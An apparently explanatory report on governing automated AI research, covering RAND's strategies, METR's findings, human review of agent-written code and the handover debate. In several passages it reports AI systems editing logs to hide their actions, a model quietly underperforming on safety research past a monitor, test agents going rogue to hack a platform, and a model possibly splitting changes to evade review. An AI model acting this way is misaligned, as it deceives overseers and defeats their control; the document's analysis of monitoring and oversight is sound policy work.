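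The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation, expects that the change could be much larger. Its paper *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* urges heads of government to prepare for years of AI progress arriving in months or less. Only thousands of people now work on frontier AI research, but a company can run many copies of an AI system at once, so automation could add the equivalent of millions more researchers. GovAI calls its evidence for an intelligence explosion preliminary. It also cites Anthropic, which reported in August 2026 that AI was completing 26% of its internal research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier.

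Experts disagree about how far this will go. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held a workshop on the question in July 2025. Its report on the workshop, *When AI Builds AI* (2026), traces the disagreements to different assumptions and discusses what new evidence could help settle them. Governments can choose measures now, without knowing which experts are right, or wait for an agreement that may come too late.

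### RAND's plan to keep options open

Before METR's report appeared, RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Secure Geopolitical Advantage on an Uncertain Path to Superintelligence* had proposed a way to handle that uncertainty. Jack Clark (2026) summarised the paper in *Import AI 473* on 21 September. Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he has a stake in how the government treats AI companies.

RAND recommends a strategy it calls Freedom of Action. It argues that nobody yet knows which policy towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) will turn out best, so the United States should spend money now to keep several policies available. The strategy aims to secure an American advantage and to make sure that humanity survives the transition to superintelligence with some control over its own future.

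The paper compares seven strategies. Under Dominance, the United States would lead AI development and suppress its rivals. Under Co-Development, it would build safe superintelligence with other countries, including China, and they would pool computing power and monitor one another. Preparedness relies on informal coordination, voluntary commitments, independent evaluation, incident reporting and the capacity to recover from accidents. A Moratorium would be a verifiable worldwide halt to AI development above set thresholds. Deterrence would combine a halt at home with pressure on foreign programmes and, if necessary, their destruction. Continuity of Society, the last resort, would keep some people alive and in charge of their own lives in scattered, self-sufficient settlements. Acceleration leaves safety to markets and competition, on the view that holding AI back is more dangerous than developing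 it.

Clark thinks current US policy is mostly Acceleration. He compares it to spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on its seatbelts, headlights or brakes.

The Moratorium best illustrates the argument for spending to keep options open. Countries would agree to stop only if each could check that the others had stopped, and the technology for checking takes time to develop. If it isn't ready when the danger becomes clear, countries won't be able to verify a halt, even if they all want one. Faster AI research brings that moment closer, so work on verification has to start earlier.

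But the strategies can also interfere with each other. If the United States builds up the means to suppress Chinese AI programmes, China has less reason to trust it as a partner in Co-Development. The labs also continue their research while the government keeps its options open, so delaying the choice leads to something close to Acceleration. This drawback grows as the research speeds up.

Other RAND researchers have drawn up related plans. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) also want people to keep meaningful control in a world shared with AI, and they want a global security architecture stable enough for rivals to build such a world. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) would focus on avoiding strategic disaster on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI),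 AI that can match people across most kinds of work, rather than on winning or slowing the race to build it. They too want to leave decision-makers as many long-term options as possible.

### Where a doubled pace matters to the plan

According to Clark's summary, the choice among the seven strategies depends mainly on five uncertainties. METR's finding is more relevant to some of these than to others. The table's last column applies the finding to RAND's scheme and is not part of RAND's paper.

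| Uncertainty | How the answer affects strategy | What a doubled pace at one lab adds |
|---|---|---|
| How close is the danger? | If it is close, buy time and build defences. If not, the case for faster development is stronger. | The lab reaches any given level of capability in half the time, if the pace holds. |
| Can people and AI coexist stably? | If they can, building advanced AI is more attractive. If not, restraint is. | Nothing direct. |
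| Can countries cooperate on restraint? | If they can, cooperative strategies become possible. If not, restraint takes coercion. | Less time to reach an agreement. |
| Can one actor gain a decisive lead? | If the United States could gain and keep one, acting alone may make sense. | The lab's lead grows if its rivals have not sped up as much. |
| Can governments suppress AI programmes? | If they can, Deterrence becomes possible. | Controls on chips may achieve less if better methods are driving progress. |

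The finding is most useful to a government on the first of these questions, but it is only half of the answer. If a dangerous capability was four years away at the old pace, it is two years away at the new one. But METR did not measure which capabilities are dangerous, and its estimate covers well-specified tasks, which may not be the ones that matter most.

It is also hard to tell whether one lab is pulling ahead. If two companies start level and one doubles its pace for a year, it will end up ahead by a year's progress at the old pace. But METR's estimate for models from all developers was 1.4, so Anthropic's rivals may have sped up too.

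Freedom of Action has four parts. The government would invest in AI safety and in tools that preserve human agency, and prepare society for disruption. It would build what RAND calls a security architecture, which includes ways to see the capabilities of frontier AI systems at home and abroad and the computing power behind them, technology for verifying agreements, and regulators with the expertise to govern AI. It would overhaul the national security agencies. And it would help citizens, companies and public bodies respond, by giving decision-makers better information, raising AI literacy and writing "break-glass" plans for a crisis.

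### Do faster models mean faster effects?

All this assumes that what happens inside a lab soon matters outside it. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan question that assumption in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published on 10 November 2026, five days after METR's report. They regard AI as transformative, expect models to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, though they don't assume that superintelligence would follow. But they argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what models can do. They therefore recommend reforming institutions, and they consider resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected defence.

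For example, suppose a model good enough to plan treatments is two years away, and hospitals will then need five years to test it, buy it and retrain their staff. Patients would feel the effect in seven years. If the lab developing the model doubled its pace, it would arrive in one year, but hospitals would still need five, so patients would feel the effect in six years, only a seventh sooner.

The calculation is very different for a criminal group that wants to break into that hospital's computers. If the necessary model is two years away and the group needs a month to learn to use it, doubling the pace of progress cuts the wait from 25 months to 13. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) similarly warns that if dangerous capabilities improve faster, governments may not recognise new threats, such as cyberattacks or help with weapons, in time to build defences. Attackers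 could also steal the models.

AI labs are organisations that change quickly. Anthropic reported a jump from 1% to 26% in five months, which few hospitals could match. So slow organisations may well delay AI's effects on most of the economy without delaying the automation of AI research.

RAND and the three researchers nevertheless agree on many practical policies. RAND's plan includes help for citizens, companies and public bodies. Stronger hospitals and better-defended computer networks would be useful whether or not research keeps accelerating. RAND and the researchers differ more over how much a government should spend on monitoring the labs.

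### A worked case: the government learns that a lab's pace has doubled

Suppose that on 5 November 2026 the US government reads METR's report and tries to act on RAND's strategy. The order and dates here are illustrative, because RAND's plan is not a timetable.

In November, the government tries to find out whether the finding is right. It needs the evidence that Anthropic redacted, and the obvious body to request it is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models. The department gave CAISI its present role in 2025, as industry's point of contact for voluntary agreements on testing. In that role, CAISI can ask for the unredacted report but has *no legal power* to require it.

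Anthropic might well agree, since an agency can read the details without passing them on to competitors. A lab that had more to hide would be less likely to cooperate. To address this, *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* proposes that developers promptly tell their home governments about certain dangers from automated AI development. That would help, but the lab would usually be the first to judge whether it had found such a danger, and a doubled pace on benchmarks might not count as one.

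US securities law already requires some disclosure, including the warnings in Anthropic's prospectus. But that law exists to protect investors, and regulators can't use it to supervise research. A lab with no plans to sell shares would not have to file a prospectus.

The government also needs people who can interpret what it receives. METR's assessment took about 27.5 weeks of one person's work. Repeating it four times a year at five companies would take about 550 weeks of work, or about a dozen people working all year, which is a small office by government standards.

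The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, recommended in August 2026 that CAISI receive at least $84 million a year, which could pay for this step. The funding was one of IFP's 23 recommendations for managing automated AI research. But CAISI can't hire until Congress approves the money, and the labs often want to employ the people best able to judge their research, as Anthropic's job offer to one of METR's team showed. This step therefore lacks staff for at least the first few months. The government could rely on the outside evaluators whom the labs have begun to let in, but the labs set the terms of that access.

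By December, the government wants to know whether other labs, including those abroad, have also sped up. RAND's plan calls for visibility into computing power, since large data centres are hard to hide and chips are easier to count than ideas. But an agency that watched only the size of training runs would have missed Anthropic's speed-up, because METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause.

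The United States once had a rule of this kind. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report training runs above a set amount of computing power, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Restoring it would not solve the problem here, because officials would need to know what the labs use their chips for. A growing share of chips running internal research agents would be a useful sign that a lab is handing its research to AI, but officials would need the company's internal records to see it. They would need new legal authority to demand those records from an American lab, and for Chinese labs they would have to depend on intelligence or an agreement.

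Early in 2027, the government has to decide whether the situation calls for one of its break-glass plans. That decision requires criteria set beforehand, and nobody has set them. The Institute for Security and Technology, which is starting a research project on the subject with an $875,000 grant, says there are no agreed signals for when recursive self-improvement should lead to closer monitoring, coordinated action or a pause.

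The pace of progress would be a poor signal by itself. METR's estimate is too uncertain to show whether a lab has passed a threshold of double the old pace, and a company that disliked the result could choose another reasonable analysis.

Recursive self-improvement would also make a poor signal, because AISI's definition requires full automation, and by then people would have left the process that the government hoped to influence. A signal based on people delegating more research to AI could give earlier warning.

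Anthropic's 26% is the sort of number a government could use. Officials might, for example, require a review when AI does a quarter of a lab's research with only high-level supervision, and stronger measures at half. This would track the role of people directly, and at Anthropic it moved far more than the benchmark pace did. It would also be easy to manipulate, because a company could reclassify work by having someone glance at it more often. The government would need a common definition and the right to inspect a sample of the work. *It has neither the agreed measure nor the legal power to impose one.*

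Meanwhile, the government can warn the people who would have to cope with more capable models. Agencies don't need new powers to brief hospitals, electricity companies or state governments, so this could start in November. But the warnings would have to be specific. A hospital can't do anything with the news that one company's models are improving twice as fast, but it could prepare if it were told to expect models by the spring that can find flaws in its software. To give that kind of warning, officials would need forecasts of particular abilities, and Anthropic redacted details of the forecasts that METR saw. The agencies would also need enough specialists to help the hospitals act on the warning.

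Most of the missing powers have to come from Congress. In *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the threat from automated AI research is serious and urgent enough for Congress to act decisively. A joint select committee brings together members of the House and the Senate to work on one subject. This could help with AI because responsibility for it is spread over many committees. Both chambers would have to create the committee, appoint its members and give it staff. It could then question the labs in public, and with subpoena power it could demand documents that CAISI can only request. Any new duties for the labs would still need a law passed by both chambers and signed by the president.

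A new Congress meets in January 2027. If it created the committee in February and received a report in August, nine months would have passed since METR's report, and no new rule would yet be in force. If the lab were working at double its earlier pace, it would have made as much progress in those nine months as it used to make in eighteen.

Other countries could do some of the work in the meantime. IFP recommends that countries with national AI institutes work together on guidelines for managing the risks of automated AI research and on the technical capacity for verification. AISI and CAISI could begin by agreeing on what to ask the labs, so that a company wouldn't have to answer two sets of questions. But Britain can't compel an American company to change how it does research in California, and any guidelines the two governments agreed on would be voluntary until one of them passed a law.

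## Arguments for keeping people in AI research

Officials can only ask a lab for its records, but the lab's own staff see the research as it happens. Several writers therefore want people to stay in AI research, with the power to stop or redirect it.

There are two kinds of argument for keeping people in AI research, and a single essay can contain both. One is that people will remain necessary because AI can't do the whole job. This is a forecast, and a better model could prove it wrong. The other is that people should remain even if AI could do the job alone. This is a judgment about who should be in control, which no model can prove wrong, but acting on it would slow the lab down.

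In an essay of 17 November 2026, Salvaggio cites METR's report and responds by defending human judgment. Much of that month's other writing on human control came from a separate dispute over "handoverism", the view that humanity should hand control of its future to a well-meaning AI. Teslo (2026) attacked that view on 11 November in *Handing over humanity*, a personal newsletter post based on conversations with people in San Francisco's AI industry, not on METR's figures. Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, gave both kinds of reason before METR's report came out, in a note on Anthropic's chart of how much of its research AI now does.

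### Will AI research go on needing people?

Salvaggio would keep people in charge of deciding what counts as an improvement and changing that standard when it stops working. The essay's main evidence is the study in which AI agents could do the engineering but didn't give up on failing approaches. The study's researchers gave the agents questions from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Without seeing the papers, the agents had to design experiments to answer the questions, run them and judge the results. Human researchers graded the work and found that the agents also made poor use of feedback.

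If Salvaggio is right, nobody has to force a lab to keep people at this step, because removing them would make its research worse. But a lab that kept its researchers only for this reason would drop them as soon as a model learned when to give up on an idea.

Narayanan's own group has found that agents lack creativity and judgment in open-ended research, but he doesn't rely on these weaknesses because developers might soon fix them. He expects AI to take over any work that people understand well enough to specify as a task. He expects people to do the work between tasks, which is hard to write down but still essential. He cites software engineering as a precedent. At many companies, AI now writes nearly all the code, but the engineers are still there and products reach users only moderately faster. He expects the same in research even if AI does 100% of the tasks in Anthropic's chart.

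The work between tasks keeps shrinking, which is a problem for this forecast. Choosing the next experiment once looked like a good example of such work, but Anthropic has already tested Claude on it, with mixed results. If everything AI learns to do is then counted as a "task", the forecast can never be wrong, and a lab can't use it to estimate how many people it will need. METR's findings also weaken Narayanan's warning against inferring faster progress from automated tasks, because they suggest that the two did go together at Anthropic. His warning against going on to infer an intelligence explosion still stands.

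An argument from costs reaches a similar conclusion with fewer assumptions about what AI can't do. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* takes up Tom Cunningham's point that a company might still want to pay people even if AI could do research autonomously. Suppose, with made-up figures, that the first $1,000 spent on agents finds ten improvements, the next $1,000 finds five and the next only two, while $1,000 spent on a researcher finds three. The company should spend its first $2,000 on agents and then hire the researcher. With better agents, the company would spend more on them first but would still hire a researcher eventually, unless AI closed the loop so completely that people added nothing.

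METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a research note of 30 November by Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud, gives some support to the idea that people and better models work well together. In this pilot, participants had eight hours of their own working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning (extra training that adapts a finished model to a particular use). Bravansky and Mahamud randomly gave each participant either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as people with Opus 4.6 got in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. But that ratio compares two models, each used by a person, so it can't show how much the person contributed. The task also had a clear numerical score, which makes it the kind of research where AI needs people least.

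### Epoch AI's trial on its own work

Epoch AI published more direct evidence on 17 November in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). Epoch gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees.

No model met that standard on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. The two models roughly tie on Epoch's benchmark index, so the benchmarks did not show this 17-point difference in work that an employer would use. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

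In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. These are failures of judgment more than of skill, and they resemble what Salvaggio and Narayanan describe. They also affect how much work is left for people. A report that is 82% as good as it should be leaves a person with more than 18% of the work, because someone has to read all of it to find the parts that fall short.

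Epoch also found that the models preferred their own output to better human work. The same bias could explain some of the preference for Claude's suggestions in Anthropic's test of research judgment, because the judge was a second copy of Claude. The bias is unlikely to explain all of that preference, since the judge usually sided with the researcher when the researcher's move had been strong.

The trial is limited evidence about frontier labs because Epoch studies trends in AI and doesn't train frontier models, and its standard is that of one employer. The trial shows that people still added something in November 2026, with the best models then on sale, but it can't show that they will in a year's time.

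### Keeping people who are no longer necessary

Narayanan also gives the second kind of reason in his note. He thinks the human bottleneck is good because it keeps people in control. He argues that they don't need to be in the loop on every task, as long as the whole process has enough points where someone can oversee it and companies invest enough in human understanding and in controlling AI. This could stop working with full recursive self-improvement, where the loop closes and those points disappear. He thinks regulators would do better to target that closed loop than to limit computing power.

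This lets a lab automate a great deal, which makes it easier to accept. But "enough" is vague, so a company whose chief executive approved a new model once a year could say that its process included a point for oversight.

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, from April 2025, recommends that developers thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their systems, and assure themselves that the systems are safe, even as they automate these processes. It also recommends that they have tools to detect internal AI agents badly misusing computing power, for example by starting unauthorised training runs. Requiring people to understand the work is stricter than requiring them to approve it, since people can approve a change without understanding it.

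Teslo argues for keeping people in AI research to preserve self-government. The essay opens with someone at a large AI lab who thinks the only option after superintelligence is rule by an AI, preferably a kind one. Teslo asks what democracy would mean in such a world, and when most of humanity is supposed to have agreed to it. Unlike the safety arguments, this one would still apply if the AI were proven to be harmless and a better researcher than any human.

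The people Teslo is answering have a serious case. The blogger Scott Alexander, quoted in the essay, writes that if people built a godlike AI and were satisfied it was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose its own direction and humanity's. If the AI really would choose better, insisting on human decisions means accepting worse ones, perhaps with lives lost as a result. Teslo doubts that anyone could establish that an AI was so benevolent. That is a strong reply about safety, but someone who values self-government for its own sake also has to say how much worse the decisions could get before self-government stopped being worth it.

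Self-government also requires more than having someone in the loop. *'Handoverism'. Who Decides?* (Parekh, 2026) lists five possible answers to its title question, from narrowest to widest: one AI, a few labs, one capital, two capitals, or billions of people. If Anthropic kept fifty engineers to approve its models' work, the research could be safer, but the answer would still be "a few labs" and voters would have no more say than before. Voters would have more say only if elected governments controlled the largest decisions, such as whether a company may let AI build its next model without people.

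In *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, Piper (2026) warned in September that OpenAI and Anthropic intend to shrink the human role in research quickly over two years, until people mainly read the results of AI's experiments and review its reports. Piper wants regulation, and points out that AI systems have already edited their own logs to hide what they did, which is a good reason not to settle for reading reports.

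The labs' leaders say they don't want a handover. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejected the idea in late November, after Axios reported that rival executives were pushing back against support for it inside Anthropic. Jan Leike, who joined Anthropic in 2024 to work on alignment, also disowned what Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, calls "the silent consensus" for a handover. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, says it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's own writing that he supports a handover, and that other Anthropic leaders have been much more explicit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, thinks Amodei's statement matches what Amodei has always said in public, but complains that most of the companies oppose a handover without a plan to avoid one.

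Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* offers a middle position, in which people would let AI systems manage the risks of advanced AI but keep the decisions that depend on values, such as how to govern the Earth in the long run. The systems would have to remain corrigible, meaning they let people correct them, and would answer to a group or institution that people ultimately run. Redwood hopes the first systems would work on making further deference safer.

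Technical choices in training affect what values the next model has, so people who hand training over to AI but keep decisions about values for themselves still give up some of those decisions. This division might be the best choice available if research were moving too fast for people to follow.

Any plan to take back control later also depends on people still knowing how to use it. *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* points out that if AI performs well, nothing exposes the loss of human skill, and maintaining that skill looks like a waste of money. People would have to keep practising making decisions when it seemed least necessary. In a lab, some researchers might still run whole projects themselves, even when agents would finish sooner.

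The table compares five of these positions. The last column is inferred from each argument, because none of the five includes a detailed enforcement plan.

| Position | Where people stay | What they can do | Main reason | Who would have to enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salvaggio | Setting the measure of improvement | Change the measure or redirect the work | Quality of research | Nobody, while it pays the lab |
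| Narayanan | Key points in the whole process | Oversee the process and keep the loop from closing | Control and safety | A regulator |
| *Bare Minimum Mitigations* | Training and safety testing | Hold up work they don't understand | Safety and accountability | The lab, with a government checking |
| Teslo | Decisions about humanity's direction | Refuse a handover | Self-government | Elected governments |
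| Redwood Research | Long-run decisions about values | Correct the AI systems | Self-government, with AI managing safety | An institution that people run |

### Fifty reviewers and 2,400 changes

Most of these positions need someone at the lab to check the work. That gets harder as AI produces more of it.

As an illustration, a lab might have 50 reviewers who each spend four hours a day checking changes to its training code. If a proper check takes 15 minutes, they can check 800 changes a day. If the lab's agents then start to produce 2,400 a day, the reviewers can either spend five minutes on each change or check a third of them properly and let the rest through unread. To check everything properly, the lab would need 150 reviewers, and more each time output rose.

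A threefold rise is small compared with the eightfold rise in code per person at Anthropic. Anthropic says its figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code without measuring their quality. But reviewers have to read the poor code as well as the good. With eight times as many changes, the 50 reviewers would have less than two minutes for each.

The position paper *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* tries to estimate how much research output people would have to supervise if AI research were automated. Reviewers have to read hypotheses and results as well as code, and it can take far longer than 15 minutes to see why an experiment is misleading.

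Checking every change quickly can catch more bad changes than checking a third of them properly. If a proper check catches nine in ten bad changes, properly checking a random third of all changes catches three in ten. Five-minute checks of every change might catch more than that if the mistakes are simple. But when a change takes ten minutes just to understand, a five-minute check catches almost nothing, and the lab's records would still show that a person had approved it.

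At that point, the person is in the loop only formally. *Types of Handoff to AIs* uses the term "decision handoff" for a situation in which AI systems make the decisions in practice and people go along with them. This can happen without anyone overruling the reviewers, who may keep their veto but never have a good enough reason to use it.

An outsider would find it hard to detect reviewers approving changes without reading them. If reviewers approve 2,390 of the day's 2,400 changes, the agents may be doing excellent work or the reviewers may have stopped reading. One way to tell would be to plant faulty changes and count how many the reviewers catch, as airports do when they test baggage screeners with false images of weapons.

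### Ways to stretch human review

The simplest remedy is sampling, in which reviewers thoroughly check a random third of the changes. Suppose they catch nine in ten of the bad changes they read, so that each bad change has a 30% chance of being caught. A single bad change will probably get through, but if an agent makes ten, the chance that all ten get through is 0.7 to the power of 10, or about 3%. Sampling is therefore a good way to discover that a model repeatedly makes bad changes, but it can't be relied on to prevent a single disastrous one.

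The timing of the review also matters. If the chosen changes must wait for approval, reviewers are in the loop for a third of the work. If reviewers read the changes after the agents have merged them, the lab loses no time, but the reviewers are now on the loop and may find a problem only after it has caused damage.

A lab can reduce the danger of a single disaster by checking *every high-stakes step*. These might include changes to how it rewards a model in training, to its safety tests, or to what its agents are allowed to do. If 120 of the 2,400 changes are of this kind, reviewers can spend an hour on each and have 80 hours left. That is enough to properly check 320 of the others, or about one in seven.

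This fits Narayanan's idea of a few well-chosen points better than it fits a rule that people approve everything. But with 2,400 changes a day, an AI system will probably decide which ones are high-stakes. A model could avoid attention by splitting a large change into several that look harmless. Even if no model does this deliberately, many small changes can add up to a large one that nobody chose.

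The third remedy is *AI-assisted review*, in which an AI system reads every change and sends people the ones that look suspicious. Suppose the lab's AI reviewer flags 240 of the 2,400 changes and catches a third of the bad ones, about the share of past bugs that Anthropic calculated for its own automated reviewer. The 50 reviewers spend half their time on the flagged changes, at 25 minutes each, and the other half on a random 400 of the remaining 2,160. If people catch every bad change they look at, the lab catches about 46% of the bad changes, compared with 33% from random sampling alone.

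The improvement depends on the AI reviewer making different mistakes from the AI author. If both are copies of the same model, they may share blind spots, and Epoch's finding that models prefer their own output to better human work adds to this concern. Monitoring can also fail where it matters most. OpenAI reported in November that its monitoring had mostly missed a model quietly underperforming on some safety research. The random sample is therefore worth keeping even when the AI reviewer seems to work well, because it is the only part of the scheme where AI doesn't influence what people check.

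Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who has also worked at OpenAI, would rely on AI monitoring on a much larger scale. As Mowshowitz summarises the proposal, AI monitoring and control would let people stay in charge, and well-behaved AI systems would stay far enough ahead of badly behaved ones to contain them. Mowshowitz praises Barak's post but sees little in it beyond gradual improvements to current methods. He adds that the plan requires a cap on the rate of progress, and that Barak doesn't know a good way to set one.

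### Rules that bind every lab

Even a lab that does all this well will work more slowly than one that doesn't. If approval takes two hours of a ten-hour project, a rival that drops it works 1.25 times as fast and is three months ahead after a year. The careful lab may then decide that it can do more good by dropping some checks to stay in the lead than by keeping them all and coming second.

The pseudonymous OpenAI employee roon, whom Mowshowitz quotes, wrote that it is easy to oppose a handoff in principle, but that organisations tend to end up speeding up the arrival of advanced AI and giving more of themselves to it, whatever their original goal. In the same exchange, Teslo said that some people in the industry want an outside force to stop them because they feel they can't stop on their own.

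A rule that bound every lab would remove the advantage of being the first to drop human approval. Salvaggio's argument doesn't require such a rule, because a lab benefits from keeping people whose judgment improves the research. A rule would be necessary to keep people whom a lab no longer needs, but keeping them is also hardest to defend, because every lab could show that it would go faster without them.

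California came closest to proposing such a rule in November. Way Into AI's newsletter *What mattered · week 47* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom proposed mandatory safety standards, an emergency power to shut AI down and a cap on self-improving AI. None of this was law. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are all based in the state, so a California law could apply to the leading American companies, but not to Chinese labs. Companies might also try to move the covered work elsewhere.

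The rule would also need to define human involvement so that a company couldn't comply just by having someone sign off. With 2,400 changes a day, requiring a person to approve every change would produce five-minute approvals. A better rule might name the few steps that must wait for a person, set a minimum time for each review, and let an inspector plant faulty changes to test whether reviewers notice them.

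Inspectors would first have to know how much of the research AI was doing. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, wants companies to tell the government how far they have automated their AI research. Reports alone may not be enough. California's attorney general, who has sued OpenAI, says the company admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times in testing but publicly reported only 27 of those cases.

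## The Hyperdimensional essay "Iron Makes Iron"

"Iron Makes Iron" is an essay about automated AI research by Dean Ball, published in Hyperdimensional, his newsletter on emerging technology and the future of governance. Ball was the main staff drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan in 2025. Since July 2026 he has led a policy team called Strategic Futures at OpenAI, which is automating its own AI research.

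Neither the text of "Iron Makes Iron" nor any quotation from it was available for this account, so it is unknown here what the title means, what the essay argues, when it appeared or whether it cites METR's assessment. Ball's earlier position is easier to establish from two essays in February 2026 and a lecture at Harvard that October. All three came before METR's assessment, so they don't show how he responded to it.

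### A workforce that never sleeps

Ball published the first essay, *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, in Hyperdimensional on 5 February, nine months before METR's assessment. He wrote that America's leading labs had begun to automate large fractions of their research and engineering. He expected each lab's effective workforce to grow within a year or two from a few thousand to tens of thousands, and then to hundreds of thousands. Most of these workers would be AI agents, which don't sleep and would become more capable every month.

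The version on the blog of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, is worded slightly differently. FAI's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) says the labs "will have begun" this automation, which makes the first sentence a forecast as well. The difference hardly mattered by the autumn, since Anthropic had reported that AI was doing about a quarter of its research and development with only high-level supervision.

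Ball's headcount is harder to check than the direction of his forecast, because an agent isn't a fixed amount of labor. A company can run one agent for a week or start a thousand for ten minutes each. But a workforce of that size would leave people little time to check its work. If a lab with 5,000 employees ran 100,000 agents day and night, each working at a person's speed, the agents would put in 16.8 million hours a week, or 84 forty-hour weeks of work for every employee. An employee who did nothing but check that work would have slightly less than half an hour for every forty hours of it.

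People could not approve every step at that ratio, but they could set the direction, read summaries and look closely at a small part of the work. Ball's forecast about the size of the workforce therefore also bears on oversight, because a lab that grew this way would have to move most of its staff from in the loop to on the loop, or leave most of its agents idle.

Ball also wrote that the only objective of these workforces would be to make themselves smarter. That is too strong if taken literally, because labs also use agents to build products and do safety research. The claim also leaves out who sets the objective. If an agent spends the night improving a training method, someone at the company gave it that job or authorized another agent to assign it. People keep some control as long as they can change the assignment, even when agents outnumber them twenty to one. But they lose that control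 if they no longer understand the research well enough to know when to change it.

It is also unclear how much the extra agents would achieve. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that models will become central to AI development, but that friction will keep the process from matching the usual picture of recursive self-improvement. He says that as a lab adds agents and computing power, it loses or repeats a larger share of the work. He draws on the "complexity brake" described by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who argued that progress gets harder as science comes closer to understanding intelligence.

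Repetition could waste a large workforce. Suppose 1,000 research ideas are worth trying, and each agent picks one at random without knowing the others' picks. With 1,000 agents, the lab tries about 632 different ideas. With 10,000 agents, it tries practically all of them, so ten times the workforce covers only about 1.6 times as many ideas. A well-run lab would avoid much of this repetition by coordinating its agents, and good agents would come up with new ideas. But coordination takes effort, and agents built from the same model may tend to think of the same ideas.

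Lambert's essay casts doubt on Ball's February forecast, though it was not a reply to "Iron Makes Iron". According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR found no such bottleneck at Anthropic, which favors Ball for now. But that finding concerns the workforce Anthropic had in October and can't rule out heavier losses at a lab with ten times as many agents.

### What government should wait for

Ball turned to policy a week later, on 12 February, in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, subtitled "What is the policymaker to do?" He began with new evidence from OpenAI, which had released GPT-5.3-Codex on the day the first part appeared. The company claimed that this coding model had helped to engineer itself. OpenAI's staff had used early versions to improve the training of later ones and to support their release. Many of its researchers and engineers said their jobs had changed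 fundamentally in two months.

This was a company's account of its own product, published on the day of release. Even taken at face value, it describes people working with a model to make the next version, which is recursive self-improvement in the loose sense but not the strict one. It is useful partly as a record of how early staff noticed the change, about nine months before METR's assessment.

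Ball had already explained his general view of government in an interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin after leaving the White House. He thought it very likely that some form of superintelligence would arrive in under twenty years. He called the use of AI in bioweapons research a real threat, and worried about dangerous imbalances of power if AI companies came to be worth $50 trillion. Yet he said that government in a democracy is "sort of meant to be reactive", because people are supposed to want something before the government responds.

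RAND's researchers, by contrast, want the government to pay for preparations before anyone knows which ones it will need. An advantage of Ball's view is that officials who wait for public demand are less likely to create powers to deal with a danger that never arrives and then keep them for other uses.

Voters, however, can only react to what they can see. They can see cyberattacks like those in July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's test agents went rogue and hacked parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and in October, when a hacker used AI agents to breach more than a hundred company websites. But if a lab's researchers gradually stopped understanding how their models were trained, there would be no visible damage, and a reactive government would learn of it only if the lab, an employee or an outside evaluator made it public. Anyone who holds Ball's view of democracy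 therefore has a strong reason to want labs to disclose how far they have automated their research.

### The Harvard lecture

When Ball gave the lecture on 22 October 2026, he had worked at OpenAI for three and a half months. His subject had shifted from how fast the labs were automating to whether people would keep running the world's institutions. The following version of his argument is based on the account in The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). The numbering and the connections between the steps are a reconstruction.

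1. AI will eventually exceed human intelligence and ability.
2. People in the AI industry have largely concluded that AI will then take increasing control of companies and governments. They accept this because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good.
3. Events so far don't fit that conclusion. If someone had described today's AI to believers five or ten years ago, they would probably have predicted far more joblessness and a far greater loss of human power than has occurred.
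4. More capable AI therefore doesn't settle who is in charge. People can use it to expand their own abilities instead of surrendering control to it.
5. They are badly prepared to do so, because nobody has offered a positive vision of how institutions should work alongside AI.

Ball concluded that people should reject the "silent consensus" and the "forfeiture of human primacy". He did not expect people to create the missing institutions in an orderly way. He predicted that AI incidents would get worse and that people would build much of frontier AI governance "in a state of crisis".

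Teslo's essay provides some independent support for the second step. The lab employee in it said that he didn't prefer rule by an AI, but that nobody could now stop superintelligence. Teslo, who had lived in San Francisco for three weeks, had already found such thinking common there. This is close to what Ball described, though a few conversations can't show how widespread it is. Ball's description also doesn't fit Scott Alexander, who would prefer a handover if the AI were fully aligned, so an argument against inevitability doesn't address his view.

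### Does low unemployment show that people are in control?

The argument depends most on its third step, which has the least support. Ball is guessing what other people would have predicted, and the Crimson's account of the lecture contains no forecasts that they actually made. If he is right, those people should be less sure that AI will displace workers at all, since they were wrong about how quickly it would. Narayanan's observation that software engineers still have jobs when AI writes nearly all the code is another reason for doubt.

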